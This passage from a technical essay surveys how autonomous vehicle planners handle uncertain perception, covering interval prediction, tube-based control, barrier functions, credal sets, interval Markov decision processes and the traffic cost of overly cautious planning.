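For one quantity, writing 0.5*x* instead of *x* − 0.5*x* avoids the overestimate. With several linked quantities, the shape of the box causes a further overestimate, known as the wrapping effect. When a driver steers back to the middle of the lane, overshoots and corrects again, the set of possible states turns around the centre of a graph of sideways position against heading. The upright box that encloses a square turned by 45° is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the software draws a new upright box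 after every 45°, the box is 16 times as wide after one full turn, although the true set is back where it started.

Leurent and colleagues explain that simulating many individual parameter values and taking the extremes avoids the wrapping effect. This often takes more computation, and the resulting set may be too small because the worst value may not be among those simulated. Step-by-step methods err towards a set that is too large, but they may become unstable.

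A later paper by Leurent, Efimov and colleagues (2019), *Interval Prediction for Continuous-Time Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, constructs a step-by-step predictor that provably stays stable under certain conditions. It separates the average behaviour, which the software can follow exactly, from the deviations, for which it assumes the worst case. Suppose the driver corrects between 40% and 60% of a speed difference each second. The average correction of 50% shrinks an interval of ±2 m/s to ±1 m/s after one second, and the deviation of up to 10 percentage points adds ±0.2 m/s, for a total of ±1.2 m/s. After five seconds, the interval is ±0.16 m/s. For linked quantities, as in the growing position interval, the method first needs coordinates in which an increase in one quantity never pushes another down. It then tests whether a set of matrix inequalities has a solution, and the width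 of the predicted interval is guaranteed to stay bounded only if one exists.

The first paper tested robust planning in a simulated roundabout, though not yet with the stable predictor. The ego vehicle earned a reward for driving fast along its route without colliding. In one experiment, the planner was given the other drivers' behavior but not their exits, and the second experiment reversed this. Leurent and colleagues compared the robust planner with a nominal planner, which picks one possibility at random and plans as if it were true, and with an oracle, which is given the true behavior and exits. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

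| Unknown | Planner | Worst run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | oracle | 9.83 | 10.84 |
| exits | nominal | 2.09 | 8.85 |
| exits | robust | 8.99 | 10.78 |
| driving behaviour | nominal | 1.99 | 9.95 |
| driving behaviour | robust | 7.88 | 10.73 |

The robust planner did far better in its worst run and also better on average, so its caution barely hurt its performance in this test. When behaviour was unknown, it scored only 0.11 less than the oracle on average. The simulator drew the other drivers from the same set of models the planner used, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a driver fits none of them.

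The planner also has to take the minimum and the maximum in the right order, so that it chooses the plan whose worst outcome is best. If it instead finds the best plan for each possible exit and then takes the worst of those results, it acts as if it would know the exit before choosing. For example, braking may be right if the other car stays on the roundabout and driving on may be right if it leaves, but neither plan is good in both cases.

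When driving behaviour is unknown, the planner scores each plan by adding up the lowest reward anywhere in the interval at each moment. The score is therefore a lower limit on the plan's total reward. It may be lower than any actual run would produce, because the worst state after one second and the worst after two may belong to different kinds of driver. This can make a good plan look worse than it is.

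### Tubes around a plan

We have assumed so far that the ego vehicle follows its plan exactly, but it steers using its estimates. If it misjudges its position in the lane, it steers wrongly and ends up somewhere else, where the camera image is different and the next estimate may have a different error. Each estimate therefore depends on the previous action, so a designer has to bound the estimation and steering errors together.

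Tube-based control puts a band around the planned path and proves that the true path stays within it. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* builds such a tube from a set-based estimator, and calls the result Perception-MPC. (MPC, or model predictive control, plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.) It splits the true state into three parts:

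$$x = \bar{x} + \tilde{x} + e$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the planned state, $\tilde{x}$ is the difference between the estimated state and the planned state, and $e$ is the difference between the true state and the estimated state. If $\tilde{x}$ and $e$ always stay within known sets, the planner can shrink the permitted region by the size of both sets and plan within what is left.

The experiment used a small wheeled robot in an area 2 m square, with a camera overhead. A neural network estimated the robot's position from the image. On 200 test images, 95% of the errors fit within a zonotope of about ±5 cm in one direction and ±7 cm in the other. From this, the designers proved that each coordinate of the estimation error stays within 10 cm and the deviation from the plan stays within 20 cm. The robot may go up to 1 m from the centre in each direction, so the planned path must stay within 0.7 m.

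If the estimation error is within 10 cm now, it is within 8.5 cm after the next image, even with the new error that image adds. The error therefore stays inside the 10 cm set from step to step.

Perception-MPC scored 9,020 on a measure that combines distance from the target with control effort, where lower is better. This was 27% lower than the 12,320 scored by a controller designed for Gaussian errors. The comparison gives a single score for each controller, and the Gaussian controller's performance depends on weights that the designers chose. The vision task was also easy, because software had reduced each image to a white square on a black background before the network processed it.

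The proof covers less than the experiment suggests. It assumes that every perception error lies in the zonotope, but 5% of the test errors fall outside it. If errors are independent, the chance that they all stay inside for twenty steps, or seven seconds, is only 36%. The proof also has a gap concerning the limits on the wheel commands. The planner tightens these limits to leave room for corrections, but with the published values a correction can need up to 1.3 units, and the wheels accept at most 1. Unless one of those values is a misprint, no planned command satisfies the tightened limit. The theory doesn't explain why the robot's actual commands stayed within the original limits.

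### Barrier functions with a margin for error

A control barrier function restricts the current action instead of the whole plan. It is a function *h* of the state that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may choose only actions *u* for which

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \geq -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which *h* changes and γ is a constant. The safety margin may shrink, but the closer it is to zero, the more slowly it has to shrink, so it never becomes negative.

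The controller only has an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume a known bound on the error of each measurement and tighten the condition to

$$\dot{h}(\hat{x}, u) + \gamma\, h(\hat{x}) \geq a + b\,\lVert u \rVert$$

The numbers *a* and *b* grow with the error bound. The term with *b* is included because an error in the state can also cause an error in the predicted effect of steering or braking, and that error grows with the size of the command.

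For a vehicle that must stay at least 20 m from a stationary obstacle and can set its speed directly, *h* is the gap minus 20 m, and it falls at the vehicle's speed. With γ = 0.5 per second and an estimated gap of 60 m, the ordinary condition permits up to 0.5 × 40 = 20 m/s. If the estimate may be wrong by 2 m, the tightened condition permits up to 0.5 × 38 = 19 m/s. With the tightened condition, the vehicle comes to rest at an estimated gap of 22 m, so the true gap is at least 20 m.

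A large error bound can leave the controller with no permitted action, like a planner whose set of safe actions is empty. If *b* is greater than the effect of the brakes on *h*, braking harder raises the right-hand side of the condition faster than the left.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues then used it on a real Segway with a stereo camera. In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022), Chou, Ozay and Berenson object that such methods use simple sensor models or need to read the entire state from a single observation. The single-observation requirement rules out any state that includes speed, because one photograph doesn't show how fast the camera was moving.

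### Planning from images

Chou and colleagues have a network read only what a single image can show, which for a car is its position and heading. An estimator then works out the speed from successive images. They use contraction theory, which studies systems whose possible paths converge. If the controller pulls the true path towards the plan, and the estimator pulls the estimate towards the truth, errors fade unless something keeps causing new ones. In simplified form, the errors obey

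$$\dot{d}_c \leq -\lambda_c d_c + L\,d_e + w_c \qquad\qquad \dot{d}_e \leq -\lambda_e d_e + w_e$$

The distance between the planned and true states is $d_c$, and the distance between the true and estimated states is $d_e$, each in suitably weighted units. The λ terms are the rates at which errors fade, and *L* measures how strongly estimation error affects the controller. Both *w* terms include outside disturbances, and $w_e$ also includes the network's error. In the car experiment, $\lambda_c$ is 2.5 per second and *L* is 3.28, so a constant estimation error causes a tracking error at most about 1.3 times as large, plus a small amount for disturbances. Solving the two inequalities gives the width of the tube along any path.

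The network's error has to have a limit, but a single limit for all situations would be loose if the network does badly in just a few. Chou and colleagues therefore also derive limits that depend on where the car plans to go. For the car, they take the worst error on any training image inside the tube and add a margin for places between those images. The margin depends on how fast the error can change from place to place, which they estimate from separate data. That estimate is valid with a chosen probability, but only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

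All of this holds only near the training data. The planner accepts a path only if the whole tube is free of obstacles and lies inside a trusted domain, where the network has been trained and the controller and estimator are known to work.

In simulation, a car with a front camera drove through a field of five obstacles whose positions varied but were known to the planner. The network had learned from 250,000 small colour and depth images. The car never left its tube in 150 runs. With a planner that ignored the trusted domain, it left its tube in 90 of 150 runs, and with one that assumed perfect knowledge of the state, it left in 60. In one crash, the plan took the car outside the region covered by the training images, and the network's error grew. The estimated state drifted from the true one, and the car followed the estimate into an obstacle.

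A simulated quadrotor gave a similar result. The full method had no violations in 150 runs, while the two simplified ones had 61 and 142. If the runs are independent, this shows with 95% confidence only that the full method's violation rate is below about 2%. Planning for the car took 2.5 minutes on average, so the vehicle has to plan before it sets off, which suits a warehouse better than a street.

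### How much error a controller can tolerate

One can also work backwards from the controller. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) calculates how wrong the perception system can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe, then checks how often the network stays within that limit.

They describe the network by a set-valued function *M*. For each true state *x* and environment *e*, such as the lighting, *M*(*x*, *e*) is a set of outputs that the network might produce. A credible set goes in the other direction, from one output to the true states that might have caused it. The requirement on *M* is that it preserves an invariant *I*, a condition that should always remain true:

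$$f(x, g(z)) \in I \quad \text{for every } x \in I,\; e \text{ and } z \in M(x, e)$$

Here *g* is the controller, which turns an output *z* into a steering command, and *f* gives the state one step later. The vehicle still satisfies the invariant after the next step, whichever output in the set the network produces, and by induction it does so after every step.

Their main case study is a lane-keeping controller for a small electric car in a simulator, using the lane-detection network LaneNet. The car had to stay within 2 m of the lane centre. They considered sideways offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15° from straight ahead, and divided these states into cells. For each cell, they did the following:

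1. They collected at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's typical output from the true state. This captures systematic errors, such as always placing the car too far to the left.
2. They searched for the output closest to that typical one that would make the controller break the invariant.
3. They set the radius of the safe set just below that distance.

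They then replaced the network with *M* in the controller's code and used a verification tool to confirm the invariant that the tracking error, a combination of offset and heading, never increases.

The last step is to count how many of the network's real outputs fall inside the safe sets. With the finest division, into 160 cells, in several cells over 90% of the outputs did. Results were better with finer cells, and better when tested on two-lane roads alone than on a mix of two-, four- and six-lane roads.

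The match was very poor near the lane centre. If a car is parallel to the lane and 1 m to the left of its centre, the controller steers right as long as the network places the car anywhere on the left, so an error of almost 1 m does no harm. The tolerable error falls to 10 cm for a car 10 cm from the centre, and to zero for a car exactly at the centre, where any steering increases the tracking error. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem, since a car near the centre and pointing straight ahead is in little danger. An invariant that only required the car to stay in a zone around the centre would avoid the problem, though the zone would have to limit the heading as well as the offset.

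The same happened wherever offset and heading cancel in the tracking error, for example when the car is left of centre but already pointing right. A second case study, of a robot driving between rows of crops, showed the same pattern.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading a 90% match as a 90% chance that the car is safe. They sampled states and environments evenly, but a real car doesn't encounter them in those proportions. The figure also describes single outputs, so it doesn't show whether the network's misses are isolated or come in long runs, for example along a worn lane marking.

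## Sets of probabilities in place of sets of states

A set of credible states leaves out how likely each state is, so a planner may brake for a very improbable hazard. A single probability does not show how well supported it is, since 3% could come from a million recorded encounters or from a network's estimate about something unfamiliar. A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, can express both the probability and the doubt about it. For a yes-or-no question, it amounts to a range, such as 1% to 20%.

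### One decision, three reports

Suppose the perception software detects something ahead that is either a hazard or a shadow. Braking causes a loss of 1 unit, from delay and discomfort, in both cases. Driving on causes no loss if the object is a shadow and a loss of 20 units if it is a hazard. If the object is a hazard with probability *p*, driving on has an average loss of 20*p*, so braking has the lower average loss once *p* exceeds 5%.

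| What the planner receives | Cost of driving on | Cost of braking | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| hazard with probability 3% | 0.6 on average | 1 | driving on |
| "hazard or shadow" | 0 or 20 | 1 | braking, in the worst case |
| hazard with probability 1% to 20% | 0.2 to 4 on average | 1 | depends on the probability |

Only the credal set shows that the evidence doesn't settle whether to brake or drive on. More data might narrow the range to between 1% and 4%, where driving on has the lower expected loss throughout, or to between 6% and 20%, where braking does.

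An ensemble of networks could supply such a range if its members disagree, although the true probability may not lie between their estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which every member has a complete set of opinions. The planner could average these opinions, but that requires knowing how much weight each deserves. If every value from 1% to 20% gets equal weight, the average is 10.5% and the planner brakes, but if most of the weight is near 1%, it drives on.

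A credible set with a stated confidence can also serve as a credal set. If the credible set is "shadow" with 99% confidence, and that confidence holds for this scene, the hazard has a probability of at most 1% and driving on has an expected cost of at most 0.2. At 95% confidence, the bound on the expected cost rises to 1, which equals the cost of braking. A planner can therefore use the confidence level to weigh the states outside the set instead of ignoring them.

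### Rules for choosing an action

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares five rules for choosing with a credal set. Several of these rules give the same result when there are only two actions, so the next table adds two more actions. The vehicle can ease off, which delays it nearly as much as braking and still does some harm if the hazard is real. It can also sound its horn and drive on, which annoys people and helps only slightly.

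| Action | Cost if shadow | Cost if hazard | Average cost for *p* from 1% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive on | 0 | 20 | 0.20 to 4.00 |
| sound horn and drive on | 0.3 | 19 | 0.49 to 4.04 |
| ease off | 0.8 | 5 | 0.84 to 1.64 |
| brake | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The names of the rules come from a literature that counts gains instead of costs and writes Γ for the set of distributions.

| Rule | What it does | Actions left |
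|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | picks the action with the lowest worst-case average cost | brake |
| Γ-maximax | picks the action with the lowest best-case average cost | drive on |
| E-admissibility | keeps every action that is cheapest under at least one distribution | drive on, brake |
| Maximality | drops an action if some other single action is cheaper under every distribution | drive on, ease off, brake |
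| Interval dominance | drops an action if its best case costs more than another action's worst case | all four |

Γ-maximin suits a planner that needs one answer and a guarantee. Troffaes describes it as the best one can do in a game against nature, where nature picks the most harmful distribution in the set. It also matches the choices many people make in an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution explains both choices, but Γ-maximin does, because it compares the lowest probability of winning each bet. That probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

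The objection to Γ-maximin is that it considers only the worst distribution. It usually returns a single action even in complete ignorance, so its answer doesn't show how much the planner knows. If the credal set contains every possible distribution over "hazard" and "shadow", the worst one makes the hazard certain, and Γ-maximin chooses as it would with an unweighted set of states. Γ-maximax also gives a single answer, but it assumes the best case, so it is a poor choice for safety.

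E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi championed, keeps any action that has the lowest expected loss under some distribution in the set. It keeps both driving on, which is best when the probability of a hazard is below 5%, and braking, which is best above 5%. It rejects easing off, which is never best. A vehicle that drove on at random in a fifth of such cases and braked in the rest would have an average loss of 0.8 for a shadow and 4.8 for a hazard, so easing off would never do better and would sometimes do worse. Troffaes counts it in favour of E-admissibility that no random mixture of actions can beat an action it keeps. This argument has less force for cars, since few people would accept one that brakes for hazards at random.

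Maximality comes from the statistician Peter Walley. It rejects an action only when some single alternative has a lower average cost under every distribution in the set. It does not reject easing off, because driving on is worse than easing off when the probability is 20%, and braking is worse when it is 1%. With only two actions, maximality always agrees with E-admissibility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast these two rules with Γ-maximin in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three reduce to minimising average cost when the set contains a single distribution.

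Interval dominance keeps even sounding the horn as an option, although driving on silently has a lower expected loss at every probability from 1% to 20%. It compares the range for driving on silently (0.20 to 4.00) with the range for the horn (0.49 to 4.04) as if *p* could differ between them, which is the dependency problem from interval arithmetic. However, it is faster than maximality. With 1,000 candidate paths, it requires 2,000 worst-case or best-case averages, while maximality requires 999,000. Any path that interval dominance drops would also fail under maximality and E-admissibility, so a planner can use it as a first filter.

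A vehicle must act, so a planner that uses one of the last three rules needs a way to choose among the remaining actions. It could apply Γ-maximin to them, which here means braking. The extra step lets the planner first detect that more than one action remains and, if there is time, take another reading.

A planner that uses credal sets can go wrong if it decides one step at a time, so it needs to compare whole courses of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on an argument by Adam Elga. Someone offers two bets on a coin of completely unknown bias. One wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. A worst-case planner that considers each bet alone refuses both, but accepting both gains 5 however the coin lands.

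### Interval Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a sequence of decisions using states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. An interval Markov decision process gives each of those probabilities as a range. In Bacci and Parker's definition (*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), a policy chooses the actions and an "environment policy" chooses the probabilities from their ranges. To be safe in the worst case, the planner assumes that the environment policy chooses the most harmful probabilities.

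Let $V_k(s)$ be the worst-case probability of a crash within the next *k* steps from state *s*. Worst-case value iteration computes it from the values for one step fewer:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min_a \; \max_{P \in \Delta(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_k(s')$$

Here $\Delta(s,a)$ contains every distribution over the next state *s′* whose probabilities lie within the ranges. The formula applies Γ-maximin at every step.

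Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a junction where a car has stopped, and tests have produced these ranges for its current speed:

| Next state | Probability | Crash probability from there |
|---|---|---|
| detects the car in time | 82% to 95% | 0 |
| detects it late | 3% to 15% | 20% |
| misses it | 1% to 5% | 90% |

To find the worst distribution, the software first gives every next state its minimum, which uses up 82 + 3 + 1 = 86%. It then assigns the remaining 14% to the most dangerous states first. "Misses it" can take 4 points before reaching its limit of 5%, and the other 10 go to "detects it late", which rises to 13%. The crash probability is

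$$0.82 \times 0 + 0.13 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 7.1\%$$

Using the upper limit for both dangerous states would give 7.5%, but the probabilities would then add up to 102%. If slowing down first has a worst case of 2%, the planner slows down, and 2% becomes the value of this state when the software calculates one step further back.

The environment policy may choose new probabilities at every step, which can make the result too pessimistic. If the detector has one fixed but unknown miss rate, the true probabilities in different states are linked, but the worst case may combine a low rate in one state with a high rate in another.

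The ranges can come from simplifying a model as well as from limited data. Bacci and Parker analyse neural networks that choose actions at random. They group similar states, and each range covers the probabilities that the network uses anywhere in a group. They assume that the network observes the state without error.

### Ranges from perception tests

Engineers can include perception in such a model by counting how often the network gives each answer for each true state, without describing how the network works. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, do this for TaxiNet, a network that helps guide aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Because pooling equal numbers of both would give about 73%, which is wrong for either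 condition, they build a separate model for each and link the models in sequence. They also derive limits on the probability of failure that hold for any order of bright and dark stretches.

Watson and colleagues treat the counted frequencies as exact probabilities, which ignores sampling error. If a detector misses 2 frames out of 100, its true miss rate could easily be 1% or 5%. The Clopper-Pearson method turns the count into a range. For 95% confidence, the upper limit is the miss rate at which two or fewer misses would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which two or more misses would have that same chance. The range is 0.2% to 7.0% for this detector, and would be 1.2% to 3.1% for 20 misses in 1,000 frames. The method avoids the bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for small counts, but it assumes that the frames are independent.

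*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds an interval Markov decision process from such ranges. In the first experiment, a simulated agent starts in a corner of a square 12 units wide. It has to get within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting either of two barriers. It knows its own position but receives only noisy estimates of the waypoint's. Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles, collected 200 estimates in each and computed a range for the probability of each estimate. They then used a model checker, a program that computes worst-case probabilities for such models, to find the lowest probability of success.

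The result is a guarantee with one probability inside another:

$$P_{\text{data}}\big(\, P(\text{success}) \geq 1 - \beta \,\big) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

The inner probability concerns what happens when the agent sets off, and β limits the agent's chance of failure. The outer probability concerns the test data, which may by bad luck give ranges that exclude the true probabilities. With ε = 5%, the guaranteed minimum probability of success was 69% from the corner and 84% from a point much closer to the waypoint.

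The actual agent did much better, succeeding in every run that they recorded under the original conditions. The bound is low partly because the model allows the agent to be anywhere in a tile, which adds movements that it could never make. Only about a fifth of the transitions in the model also occur in the real system. Tile size matters a great deal, too. In a separate comparison, tiles 1 unit wide gave a guarantee of only 3.6%, and tiles 0.75 units wide gave 69.5%. (The comparison gives 99.98% for the 0.5-unit tiles of the main experiment, which doesn't fit the main results, so the exact figures need some caution.)

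The stated 95% confidence also seems too high for the model as a whole. The published formula divides ε among the possible estimates in one tile, but not among the 576 tiles, so the 95% applies to each tile separately. The ranges would have to be wider for it to hold for all tiles at once.

### Checking the ranges in a new environment

Ranges measured in one environment may be wrong in another, so Peper and colleagues added a validation step. They count the estimates in each tile again in the new environment. They start with a belief that treats all frequencies as equally plausible, update it with the new counts, and calculate the probability that the true frequencies lie within the old ranges.

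Suppose the model allows a single range of miss rates, 1% to 5%, and the detector misses 3 of 100 frames in a new city. The probability that the true rate is in this range is then only about 73%, even though the observed rate of 3% is the midpoint of the range. With 30 misses in 1,000 frames, the probability is over 99%. A low probability can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that there is too little data.

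Peper and colleagues tested the method on four datasets from the original environment and ten from environments where the waypoint estimates were shifted by 2.45 to 3 units. The original datasets scored 65% to 78%. The shifted ones all scored zero when rounded to four decimal places, and the agent's success rate in those environments fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because the data didn't show clearly whether those environments still fitted the model.

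These scores are medians over the tiles, so up to half of the tiles may have done worse. The theorem that extends the safety guarantee to a new environment applies to the most conservative version of the score, which uses the worst tile. Peper and colleagues explain that the worst tile often has very few observations, which makes its score low and unstable. A median score of 78% is therefore useful for detecting change, but it doesn't mean we can be 78% confident that the vehicle is safe.

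Their second system is a simulated car in a valley, which must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb out. A network estimates its position from noisy images. The model has 1,008 tiles, with 100 images in each, and about 23,000 transitions. They report a guaranteed success probability of 99.91% from two starting points, but in both the car is already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed. They name scale as the method's most obvious limitation. A street scene with several road users would need far more tiles than a single car described only by its position and speed.

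### Probabilities for sets of outcomes

Sometimes engineers know the probability of a group of outcomes but not how it divides among them. For instance, they may know from tests that a pedestrian detector responds correctly in 80% of cases, but know nothing about which way the pedestrian will then turn. Yu, Li and colleagues plan for this in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* with set-valued transitions, which assign a probability to a whole set of next states.

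In their example, a robot moves across a map of hexagonal cells. When it tries to go forward from one particular cell, it has an 80% chance of moving correctly, but it could then end up in either of two cells, because it doesn't know exactly where in its own cell it started. It has a 10% chance of ending up in each of two other cells. The planner assumes the worse outcome within each set and averages over the sets:

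$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{\Theta} P(\Theta \mid s, a)\, \min_{s' \in \Theta} V(s')$$

*V* is now a probability of success, and Θ is a set of next states. Suppose the two forward cells have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the other two have 0.5 and 0.7. The value of moving forward is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.6. This calculation is simpler than with ranges because the software only has to find the worst member of each set, not distribute leftover probability.

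Yu and colleagues required the robot to keep visiting three areas forever without entering an obstacle. They first find the winning region, which contains every state from which the robot can do this with certainty. The robot must then reach that region. An ordinary planner can assume that a robot with a fixed chance of entering a cell on each attempt will eventually enter it. This assumption fails with set-valued transitions, because an adversary could always choose the other cell in the set.

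On a map of 10 by 5 cells, the guaranteed probability of success was 85%, and the robot succeeded in 868 of 1,000 simulated runs. The simulations drew probabilities from each set at random instead of adversarially and stopped after 2,000 steps, so they are a fairly weak test of the guarantee. Computing the strategy took about ten seconds for this map and nearly five minutes for one of 20 by 10 cells, which is fast enough to plan in advance but far too slow to replan in traffic.

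### Three misses in a row

Like a single miss rate, a range doesn't show whether misses occur together. Suppose a detector misses a stopped car in 1% to 5% of frames. If the frames are independent, it misses three particular frames in a row with a probability between

$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{-4}$$

If the frames aren't independent, the probability can be as high as 5%, since the detector may miss either all three or none. That is 400 times the upper limit for independent frames.

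This assumption can be implicit in an interval Markov decision process. If the states record only the distance to the stopped car, the 5% limit applies in each frame regardless of the previous result, so the probability of three misses in a row is at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. To allow for runs of misses, engineers have to include the previous result in the state and measure the miss rate after a miss separately. If that rate is between 60% and 80%, the probability of three misses in a row is between 0.36% and 3.2%.

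Peper and colleagues count estimates tile by tile, so their counts contain no information about runs. This doesn't matter for their simulated agent if the noise is independent at each step, but it would for a real camera.

### Planning with a single belief

The main alternative is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The planner keeps one probability distribution over the possible states, called its belief, and updates it after every observation using Bayes' rule. It then chooses the actions with the lowest expected total penalty. This lets it take the value of information into account. For example, it may edge forward past a parked van because a better view of the road is worth a short delay.

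The decision about the hazard depends on the planner's initial belief, or prior. A planner with a prior of 3% drives on, while one with a prior of 20% brakes. More evidence can make this difference in priors unimportant. Suppose a second detector raises an alarm for 95% of hazards and 10% of shadows, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The table shows the update for both ends of the credal set.

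| Hazard probability before | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 70% | 1.4% |

After an alarm, both probabilities are above 5%, so the planner brakes. Without an alarm, both are below 5%, so it drives on. The choice of prior no longer affects the decision.

Credal sets have their own problems with learning. A planner that starts from complete ignorance, with a range of 0% to 100%, still has that range after the alarm, because the set includes priors of exactly 0 and 1, and no evidence can change those. A designer therefore has to exclude the extremes, which is itself an assumption. New evidence can also widen a range, an effect called dilation. Suppose a hazard has a probability of exactly 50%, and a warning lamp is wired to light either only for hazards or only for clear roads, but nobody knows which. Whether the lamp lights or stays dark, the hazard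 is certain under one wiring and impossible under the other, so the range becomes 0% to 100%. With a single belief, free information never makes a decision worse on average, but dilation undermines this result for credal sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several attempts to explain the effect or limit its damage, none of which has settled the debate.

Computation limits both approaches. A belief over 1,000 states consists of 1,000 numbers, and the planner has to compute how each possible observation would change them. Exact solutions are practical only for small problems, so vehicles have to rely on approximations, such as sampling some of the possible futures. An interval Markov decision process is much easier to solve, but only because it assumes that the controller knows the current state. Peper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by checking an existing controller,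 which acts on its estimates, instead of computing a new one. A planner that has to choose actions from uncertain estimates, and whose probabilities are also uncertain, needs a set of beliefs, as in the interval POMDPs of Scarbro and Mangal.

The choice also depends on what the user has to justify. A single belief suits designers who have good statistics for the roads their vehicles use and who want smooth, efficient driving. Someone who must approve the vehicle may prefer ranges, because each range can be traced to a number of test frames, while a prior for rare hazards is often a guess. Philosophers disagree along similar lines. Jon Williamson favors a single distribution, arguing that sets of probabilities lead to paralysis when their members disagree. Mark Kaplan calls the demand for an exact number "false precision", because a person forced to name one may have no reason for choosing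 it.

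## What the caution costs and how it can be reduced

A vehicle that takes an action only if every state in its credible set permits it will sometimes brake unnecessarily, wait when the road is clear, or keep a longer gap than it needs. Koopman and colleagues use "permissiveness" to mean how freely a system can operate without violating its safety constraints. Caution lowers permissiveness, and engineers measure the loss in several ways.

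### Measuring the loss

The most direct measure is the share of safe actions that the planner forbids. If the true state is *s* and the credible set *S* covers it, that share is

$$1 - \frac{|\text{Safe}(S)|}{|\text{Safe}(s)|}$$

where the bars stand for the size of a set. Take the earlier case of a measured gap of 108 m at 30 m/s, and suppose both measurements are exactly right. The required distance is then 102.75 m, so the ego vehicle may choose any acceleration from full braking, say −8 m/s², up to 2 m/s². With 95% intervals the gap fails the test, and once the response time is over, only −8 to −4 m/s² is left. The planner has forbidden 60% of the safe actions. With 68% intervals it forbids none.

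Engineers need the true state to calculate this measure, so they can use it only in simulation or on recorded drives with better reference sensors. The measure also gives every action equal weight, although a ban on accelerating makes no difference to a vehicle already at its target speed.

Most experiments therefore report average speed, the share of trips completed, how often the vehicle brakes unnecessarily, and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), which passengers feel. No single measure is enough. For example, the taxiway robot that Scarbro and colleagues tested avoided some failures only because it got stuck first, so its failure rate looked good while its completion rate fell.

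Caution reduces the capacity of the whole road. The figures in the table are for cars that are 5 m long, all travel at 30 m/s and keep the same gap.

| Gap | Reason for it | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | two-second rule of thumb | 1,660 |
| 102.75 m | RSS with exact measurements | 1,000 |
| 110 m | RSS with a 95% speed interval | 940 |
| 159 m | RSS, object may be stationary | 660 |

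The speed interval reduces capacity by about 6%. With these parameters, the RSS rule itself reduces capacity by 40% compared with the rule of thumb, so a better speed sensor can recover only a small part of the loss. Doubt about the class reduces capacity by a third, much more than the speed interval does.

### The freezing robot

Since an action has to be safe for every state in the credible set, a larger set can only take actions away:

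$$S \subseteq S' \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{Safe}(S') \subseteq \text{Safe}(S)$$

In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove the same thing for regions of road: the more space another car might occupy, the less is left for the ego vehicle. If the set of positions the other car might occupy keeps growing, the ego vehicle eventually has no space left.

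In a busy enough place, the planner can't rule out a collision on any path, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Even one pedestrian can cause it. Someone in the middle of a corridor 6 m wide who may walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 3 m after two seconds, which covers the corridor's full width. A robot that has to avoid all of that space can't pass.

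Better predictions help in this corridor, but Trautman and Krause argue that they aren't enough in a dense crowd. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk if it weren't there, the gaps between them could be narrower than the robot, and it would freeze. People get through crowds because everyone gives way a little, and a prediction that treats each person separately leaves this out. Trautman and Krause therefore predict the paths of the robot and the people together, so that paths on which they make room for each other count as likely.

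The same thing happens on a motorway slip road. If the ego vehicle needs 102.75 m to the car ahead and the car behind needs the same distance, the ego vehicle can merge only into a gap of about 210 m. The gaps are 60 m in traffic that follows the two-second rule, so it waits at the end of the slip road until the traffic thins out, whereas human drivers can merge because another driver slows down.

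I think the argument from cooperation correctly explains why robots freeze, but it doesn't replace the guarantee, because a driver looking at a phone doesn't ease off. A planner can signal and edge over to invite others to make room, as long as it keeps a way out in case they don't.

### When caution itself is dangerous

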